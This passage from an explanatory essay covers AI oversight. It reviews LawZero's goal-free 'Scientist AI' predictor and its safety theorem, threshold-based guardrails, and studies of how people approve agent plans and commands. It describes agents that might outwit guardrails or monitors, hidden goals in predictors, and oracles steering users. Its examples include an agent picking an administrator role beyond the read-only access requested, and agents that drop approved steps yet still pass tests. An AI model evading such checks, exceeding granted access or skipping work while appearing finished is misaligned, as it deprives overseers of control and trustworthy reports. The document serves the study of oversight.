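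As with the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's 2012 example, people can't tell by reading a protein design whether it will work, so the protein has to be tested physically. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that proteins based on designs its general-purpose model made with help from specialised models showed evidence of binding to five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

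With such a test, a low success rate is acceptable. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 contains at least one that binds about 90% of the time. The same arithmetic worked against the manager with 500 plans. Whether a large search helps or harms people depends on whether the check measures what they want or how convincing something looks. Binding is only a small part of what a patient needs from a drug, so a search for strong binders could still favour a toxic protein.

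Trying out a system's output in practice reveals effects that nobody thought to test for, such as the new faults in Bun that its tests had missed. Bun's developers could fix these faults because such faults usually leave the source code intact.

### Plans in business and politics

Plans for a company or a government rarely allow all these checks:

| Check | What it can establish | Closest equivalent for a business or political plan |
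|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That a conclusion follows from exact assumptions | Checking that a budget adds up, or that a script obeys a written rule |
| Laboratory test | Whether something works under controlled conditions | A pilot in a few shops or towns |
| Expert reading | Whether specialists can find a fault | Review by lawyers, economists or engineers |
| Trial in use | What happens under real conditions | A gradual launch that people can reverse |

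A machine could prove that a script leaves at least one copy of every database, provided the record of copies is accurate. Nobody has axioms for how customers behave, so a machine couldn't prove that they will accept a price rise without making assumptions about them, and someone would have to judge whether those assumptions are true.

Pilots provide better evidence. A chain of shops can raise prices in ten branches and compare them with ten others, and a government can test a benefit in a few towns. But some effects appear only at full scale. If one town pays residents to retrain as electricians, they may all find work, but a national programme could train more electricians than there are jobs. Rivals and voters may also respond differently to a national policy than to a pilot.

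Even after carrying out a plan, people may see that something went wrong without being able to tell whether the plan caused it. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one component can't tell whether that component caused the failure. A government that changes taxes during a recession has the same problem, because it never sees what the economy would have done otherwise.

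Experts can nearly always read a plan, but a persuasive plan can defeat this check more easily than any other. For a merger, an election campaign or a decision to go to war, expert reading may be the only check available before the plan is carried out. People can still ask for rival plans and have critics argue against each one, as the advisers did in deception chess, but they can't settle the critics' disagreements with a proof checker like Lean or a laboratory test.

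People can sometimes carry out a plan in a way that lets them test it first. If the company moves its old snapshots to cheaper storage for three months before deleting them, anyone who needs them has time to complain, though the company gives up some of the savings. A central bank that announces a bank's weakness can't arrange a similar delay, because depositors may start withdrawing their money within minutes.

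## 2025–2026: Predictors built to have no goals

An AI's persuasive plan is less worrying if the AI has nothing to gain from persuading anyone. Since 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award in 2018, has been trying to design an AI adviser like that. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", an oracle that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They hoped it would help scientists do research, companies check what their AI agents were about to do, and AI researchers build more capable systems safely. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

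### Intelligence without preferences

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of the design, breaks agency down into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal, as a chess program favours winning. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. All three are matters of degree, and a system is an agent to the extent that it has all of them. LawZero wants to keep intelligence, restrict affordances and remove goal-directedness.

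Karnofsky's tool had few affordances because its program ended in "report" instead of "execute", but the earlier lines still searched for the action with the highest score. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor with no such search. It takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns a probability, such as 0.05. Someone else has to supply the statement, as in the shorter of the two sketches Karnofsky sent to Tallinn.

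### Recording who said what

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Bengio thinks they absorb human drives such as self-preservation this way, and that later training on people's approval teaches them to please. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training text so that each record either states a fact or reports what someone said, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts.

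In the cloud-bill example, a snapshot's size, as output by a program, would count as a fact. A note calling the snapshot an old test copy would become "An engineer wrote on 3 March that this snapshot was an old test copy", which is true even if the engineer was wrong. During training, the predictor has to explain why such records exist, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. It therefore has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given the rest of the data. If 50 other documents repeat the note, the best explanation may be that people copied it from one another.

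People then put their questions in the form reserved for facts. An ordinary language model completes a text as a person might, whereas the predictor should estimate the probability that the statement is true. But the data contain few verified facts about psychology or politics, where people most want answers. Bengio expects the predictor to learn the factual form from mathematics, software and scientific measurements and then apply it to other subjects. He says that if it has too little information about a subject, its answers will stay well away from 0 and 1. However, the predictor might instead learn to treat statements in factual form as things most people would say, and it would then report popular errors with confidence.

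### Training only on the past

LawZero's other main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that the training signal doesn't depend on what a prediction leads to. The predictor's score depends only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of past data. Developers can't reward it for its effects in the world, or choose between two versions by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. If they later learn what a forecast led to, they can add it as an ordinary observation to the data for a new training run.

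Bengio argues that earlier researchers wrongly assumed an oracle would learn from rewards for accurately forecasting future events. Such an oracle could get more reward by making the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares it to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly for Brazil. A system that developers score only on last year's matches cannot raise its score this way. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers, including performative answers, which influence the outcomes they predict, by estimating what would follow if it gave a particular answer.

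Customers could undermine this without changing the training code if they always bought the predictor with the best record. Hudson had described this route to steering.

Doing science also requires coming up with hypotheses, so the design adds a generator that proposes explanations and arguments. A neutral estimator, which gives probabilities, then evaluates each one. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral or even honest. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted source.

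This is safer than having a manager pick the most convincing of 500 plans, because the system can average its estimate over several sets of explanations instead of choosing the most persuasive. It can also show users the statements behind a prediction so they can check them. But the average leaves out any explanation the generator doesn't produce. If it never produces the explanation that a snapshot might be the only backup, users won't find that possibility when they check the reasoning.

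### The safety theorem

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a safety case for the predictor. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addresses the worry that training could produce a predictor with hidden goals even if nothing rewards such goals.

The argument starts with a harm *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit *A*<sub>safe</sub> on how much extra risk of *H* is acceptable. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would add more risk than this, compared with a system that never answers, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The main theorem is

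ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous predictors) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after *t* steps of training. The predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within any group.

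Before training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>. The share after training is therefore at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> in every group, and averaging over the groups proves the theorem. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

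Almost everything therefore depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Argument for it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss (*R*<sub>shell</sub> is small) | Serious harm takes many coordinated errors | Search for dangerous predictors with similar loss |
| Training doesn't favour them much (*C*<sub>bad</sub> is small) | Nothing in training rewards their effects | See whether information used in training reveals which predictors are dangerous |
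| Training contains no signal about consequences | Developers can design it that way | Hard to establish from the predictor's behaviour |
| The data and the predictor's starting beliefs are neutral | Rigging them would be difficult | The safety case excludes deliberate rigging |
| An ideal predictor would itself be safe enough behind the guardrail | None in general | Check each planned use separately |

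The inequality needs only a finite *C*<sub>bad</sub>, but it is reassuring only if the other assumptions hold too. The safety case reports no experiments on any of these assumptions and leaves testing to future work. Experiments could show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but they couldn't prove on their own that it is small. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate thousands of good predictors by chance and count the dangerous ones.

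Bengio and colleagues explain why they expect dangerous predictors to be rare, using the example of a predictor that serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

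Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the result can be very different. If 1% of predictors have learned that flattery is harmless, that single mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would be 1%. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because training penalises contradictions with other things the predictor has learned.

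### Could a strong predictor still develop goals?

In the discussion of Armstrong's contest, Christiano objected that training can produce a system whose goals differ from what its developers reward. According to the safety case, a hidden goal in the predictor would either show up in the explanations or require a long series of wrong answers about safety, which training would penalise. This doesn't prove that the predictor won't develop such a goal.

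The strength of that penalty depends on how often safety questions appear in training. If only 100 of ten billion training questions matter to a harmful plan, a predictor could get all of them wrong and barely lower its average score. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give safety questions a substantial weight. That helps if the developers know which questions are relevant to the harm.

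The predictor might also have learned something that its explanations can't express. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that Scientist AI might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The safety case more cautiously describes the problem as only partly solved.

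In April 2026, Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, about how LawZero planned to test the idea. One experiment would train small models from scratch and compare their honesty and abilities with those of ordinary models of the same size. Another would take a large existing model and continue its training with the new method. This is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply because the model didn't start from random settings. LawZero had already found that almost any further training lowered the benchmark scores of most openly available models, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on the benchmarks. That makes it harder to tell whether honesty reduces a model's real abilities.

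### Blocking actions above a threshold

LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, a separate program queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The predictor doesn't need a goal for this, and Bengio thinks it would be more trustworthy than current monitors, which are either small models that a more capable agent could outwit or large agents that might themselves be deceptive.

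The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The user receives "noprediction" instead of a number.

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total harm. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the guardrail blocks any with an estimated chance of harm of 0.001 or more. If every action is just under the threshold and the estimates are accurate, the company should expect up to ten harms a day:

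| Threshold per action | Most harms to expect per day | Chance of at least one harm that day, if actions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

In practice, most actions would probably be far below the threshold. But if caution takes time, an agent that searches for the fastest way to do its job may often end up just under the threshold.

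Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish the limit for each answer from the limit for the whole system. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget that it uses up as it works. With a budget of 0.1 expected harms a day, the company's agents could take 100 actions at a risk of 0.001 each. The other 9,900 actions would have to wait unless they were safer or someone approved them.

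The safety case measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is about as large as a rise from 1% to 9%, so a single threshold would treat the two alike, although the second adds about 9,000 times as much expected harm.

A stricter threshold is also harder to check. If the guardrail's estimates are all close to one in 1,000, 10,000 actions a day should lead to about ten harms a day, so the company would soon notice if there were 30. If the estimates are close to one in ten million, the company would expect a single harm in almost three years, and could hardly tell a good estimate from one ten times too low.

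### What the guardrail knows about command 27

Suppose the guardrail checks the agent in the cloud-bill example. The agent proposes command 27, which would delete the snapshot with the only backups, but the predictor may have no record of what that snapshot contains. If its only data is that one in 2,000 old snapshots holds something irreplaceable, it correctly estimates from that data a risk of 0.0005. This is below the threshold of 0.001, so the guardrail allows the command and the company loses its backups.

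The predictor hasn't lied, and its estimate may be right on average. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses the distinction between truthfulness, meaning that what a system states is true, and honesty, meaning that the system believes what it states. The safety case is about honesty and does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

To address such gaps, Bengio proposes that the system also estimate how reliable each answer is. If it estimated the risk at 0.0005 but possibly as high as 0.05, the guardrail could block the command. But most of the 40 commands contain only an instruction and an identifier, so the guardrail might block nearly all of them for the same reason. The company would then have to supply better records or check the snapshots itself.

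The predictor also keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the program around it has to supply a record of what the agent has already done, such as deleting another copy of the backups at command 12.

The design also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Withholding an answer is usually safe, but an agent may be stopped partway through a task. If an agent moving a database has shut down the old server and the guardrail blocks the command to start the new one, customers can't use the service. Bengio and colleagues say agents need a separate safe fallback for such cases.

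With a guardrail, people no longer judge each action. They decide in advance which harms count and how much risk to accept. Bengio regards these decisions as a choice for society. A manager can understand a risk limit of one in 1,000 much more easily than 40 lines of code. But the limit doesn't help the manager understand any particular command, so the manager depends on the predictor to assess it.

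### From predictor back to agent

According to the safety case, its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. They cover goals that arise inside the predictor, not goals that a user supplies from outside. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agents built on the predictor from the guarantees.

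Turning the predictor into an agent takes little work. A program could list ways to cut the cloud bill and query the predictor for the probability that each would save at least $300 a month without losing any data the company needs. If the predictor gives 90% for deleting old snapshots and 97% for deleting unattached disks, the program deletes the disks. This is Karnofsky's longer program with "execute" as its last line, and is much the same as Tallinn's master program.

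Fornasiere and colleagues suggest requiring the public to put questions in factual form and barring questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. These restrictions would block some requests for plans, but a user could still submit thousands of factual statements like "Deleting these disks will save at least $300 a month" and carry out the best option. The guardrail can block the dangerous statements, but it can't prevent planning in general without also blocking most useful questions.

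In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio no longer treated this as a misuse of the design. He acknowledged that he had put too much emphasis on systems without agency, since companies want agents. He said LawZero's next step after the guardrail was to build an agent that would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

The main danger he described is that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He proposed training one network to do both jobs, so that developers can keep the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate well. He said that similar mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. The safety case published three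 months later does not include a proof of this, and LawZero describes agents as current research.

Such an agent would weaken Branwen's argument that tools lose out to agents because tools can't choose their own experiments. Bengio said the predictor could estimate how much researchers would learn from each experiment, and an agent could then choose the most informative safe one. If two theories fit the data equally well, the predictor alone averages their predictions and doesn't choose an experiment to decide between them.

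In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI was meant to be safe largely because it didn't act. The extension allows it to act, so its safety depends instead on whether its estimates are honest and whether people have stated its goals in code that others can inspect. An auditor can easily see whether a program sends commands to a server, but once training is over, it is much harder to establish whether a model was ever rewarded for the effects of its answers.

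When the predictor only gives probabilities, someone at the company compares them and decides what to do. Once a program does this instead, that person at most sets the goal, the list of harms and the threshold.

### Text as action

In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an oracle in a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. It has less control and can do less at once than a robot, but its answers still change what happens next. They add that an oracle trying to reduce its future errors would have an incentive to steer events and its users.

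The argument about incentives applies to an oracle that benefits from future accuracy. Bengio's predictor wouldn't benefit, provided that its training really contains no signal about consequences. But Heitzig also points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on training.

An oracle can also behave like an agent before it answers. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that break a goal into parts, prompt themselves with intermediate questions, revise their plans and decide when to stop, then return a single response. Some also change files or databases along the way. The user sees only the response and can't tell from it whether the system did any of this. LawZero's design puts such steps in separate code that auditors can read, so checking them depends on someone reading that code.

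Genewein and colleagues accept that a very capable AI need not be an agent, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Bengio hopes to change this by offering companies a safe and competitive agent. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size, because it would reason more coherently, but no published comparison supports this yet. He said the agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by then, far too little to pay for that much computing power.

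*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a further objection to oracles, including Scientist AI. An oracle can help defenders more than attackers only if its designers build in some information about which uses are good, so they have to solve part of the problem of giving AI human values. Bostrom's worry about the power an oracle gives its owner also applies.

LawZero avoids a formal definition of harm by describing it in ordinary language. If a description has several meanings, the predictor should allow for all of them and become less certain, which makes the guardrail more cautious. People still have to choose the description, and Bengio and colleagues call this choice very difficult and don't resolve it.

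LawZero also accepts that access would need regulation. Bengio told Wiblin that it now seemed more likely to him that a small group would use AI to seize power than that people would lose control of AI, because he saw a way to prevent the loss of control. A guardrail doesn't protect against whoever sets its threshold, and someone who wants a dangerous agent can remove the guardrail. He therefore wants a coalition of countries to control the most advanced systems, so that no single government or company decides what those systems may do.

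## 2025–2026: How people approve plans and actions

LawZero's guardrail would judge an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic has already made a similar change in Claude Code, where an automated check now makes most of the decisions that users previously made through approval prompts. The company published data on how users answered those prompts. Since 2025, several research groups have also tested how well people review an agent's plans and actions.

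### Why people refuse more plans than commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but a high approval rate isn't enough to prove it, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

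The percentages also cover different amounts of work, since a plan describes a whole task and a prompt only one step. Someone who refused 3% of commands at random would have about a 70% chance of refusing at least one of the 40 commands in the cloud-bill example, but only a 3% chance of refusing command 27.

People can also reject a plan without noticing any danger in it. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, users can choose to keep planning instead of approving a plan. A manager might do this to get a shorter plan, or one that starts with the unattached disks. If Anthropic counts that as a rejection, the 39% includes many requests for a revised plan, which may still delete the only backups.

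Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded in *Waypoint* what 16 developers asked for when they reviewed plans. Each developer reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another in a review tool the researchers had built. In the ordinary mode, the developers made 54 separate requests and comments. Twelve were about how the plan was presented, eleven asked for clarification, and seven corrected or added a requirement for the software.

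In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened while an agent was working because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Plans may also be easier to judge, since they use ordinary language and arrive before the work starts, when changing course is still easy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers far less information than a plan or a display of changes to a file. People who switch on plan mode have also already decided that they want to discuss the task. Anthropic's percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

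### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

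The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they refused six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
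| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check caught alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they caught few of the commands it missed. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the check were in place. They might read more carefully because they had fewer prompts to answer, or less carefully because they trusted the check.

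Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's success rate stayed the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but some of it could be because testers who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

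People working on their own projects might do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But the testers' task was also easier than catching command 27, because their commands were clearly dangerous, while a command that deletes an old snapshot looks routine. The experiment also compared people with a product that Anthropic sells.

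Developers' own accounts suggest that inattention isn't limited to paid testers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Seventy percent of those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

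### Handing approval to an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check. For riskier actions, a second AI model decides whether to allow them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

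In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because the role gave more access than the person had requested. An approval prompt would have shown the role's name, but a busy user might not have known how much power it gave.

In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

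Anthropic examined real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every action himself when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm and could have the worse record even if manual review were the better safeguard. The comparison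 also covers only sessions that Anthropic's systems had already flagged, so the percentages don't apply to Claude Code sessions in general.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026, the company made the check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had chosen another default could keep it. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The rule can still be stricter for unattended use. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a program runs Claude Code without setting a mode, actions that need approval fail unless someone has authorised them in advance.

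Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among the customers in Vorwerck's article, one engineer reviews what Claude writes about colleagues' code before it is sent, and a manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages.

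To follow this advice, users have to recognise a high-stakes task before it begins. The cloud bill task looks routine, so a manager might leave it to auto mode without realising that one of the snapshots holds the only backups.

Users can also watch an agent instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude Code work alone more often but also interrupt it more often. This suggests that they still supervise it. But interrupting helps only if the person reacts before the harm is done, and PocketOS's database and backups disappeared in nine seconds.

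### What a prompt shows

A person who reads every prompt may still not learn what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let actions go ahead without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may not show what the script contains.

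Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read approval prompts carefully, while 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision in future, since the user may only be tired or under pressure to finish the work.

People did considerably better in an experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel and money, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

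Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their success depended heavily on the action. Of 34 people, 7 allowed the assistant to announce publicly that they were travelling, 12 allowed it to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 allowed it to call the airport.

Plain language alone can't be credited for the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%, because the experiments differ in other ways. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Participants who kept finding problems had a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also counted actions such as buying a $25 lounge pass, which some people may have been happy to accept.

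For a second group, an automated check allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. When a check leaves the final decision to a person, spotting a problem helps only if the person then refuses the action.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. Yan found that this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the assistant was about to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. In the cloud bill example, an "ask" rule for deletions would still leave the manager to decide on command 27 when the prompt appeared.

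### Reviewing and editing a plan

If prompts to approve single commands come too often and show too little, people might do better by reviewing the plan before anything happens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant handled six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Half the participants could edit its plan before it began, and half, assigned independently, supervised its actions one at a time and could correct them. This produced four groups, including one that did neither.

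Three of the tasks had flawed plans, and for those only 3–27% of participants, depending on the task and group, judged correctly whether to trust the plan. For the three tasks with good plans, 75–97% did. Most people trusted a clearly organised plan whether or not it was right, and being able to edit it didn't improve their judgement.

Editing a plan and supervising its execution helped with different mistakes, as three of the tasks illustrate:

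| What participants could do | Correct results, all six tasks | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarm (good plan) | Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Supervise actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step and left out the second. People who supervised the actions couldn't add a step, so none of them succeeded. Those who edited the plan could split the step in two, but few got the right result. In the alarm task, the original plan was good, and some people made it worse by editing it.

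The trip's plan was also good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could catch this mistake only once it happened. He et al. conclude that involving users in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The evidence is limited, since supervising actions significantly improved results only in the trip task. Taking part in either stage also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

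A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date, but people still have to choose when to review. A person who reads the plan can catch a missing step, but not a wrong choice that the agent will make later. In the cloud bill example, a manager could approve a sensible plan to delete "snapshots that nobody needs" and then have to catch the agent's mistake about which snapshots those are.

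In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people read plans more critically. They gave 214 people five writing tasks with AI-generated plans and drafts, three of which contained a deliberate error. Before their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

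People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked to consider what might fail, but not significantly less often than those who received no question. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question, so the results don't establish that such questions help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people shown an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

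Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, also marks a plan's assumptions and the evidence for each. Developers can comment directly on a sentence instead of describing it in a chat. Felder's team designed the tool after interviewing ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect the result later. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

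With Waypoint, the 16 developers in the experiment spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan mode. They made 83 requests and comments instead of 54, including 20 requests for tests or other evidence, up from six. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes, although their scores on a short comprehension quiz were not significantly different.

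The agents didn't always do what the developers had approved. Felder and colleagues had them carry out all 32 plans without supervision, then checked whether they followed the developers' requests that had made it into the plans. The agents followed 11 of 18 requests in plans from the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 in plans from Waypoint. Most of the requests they dropped from the ordinary-mode plans concerned tests or final checks. One agent built only the server side of a program and left out the planned changes to its website and mobile app, yet the result passed all the researchers' tests of what the task required.

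The same gap can appear within a single step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common mistake in an early study of agents was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it carried out. Even careful reading of a preview can't catch this unless someone also compares the description with the command or its result.

### Military targets approved at speed

Palantir's AI targeting-support system, Maven, contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

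A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. Ten people working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, and a hundred would have nearly two and a half hours. So the pace alone doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target.

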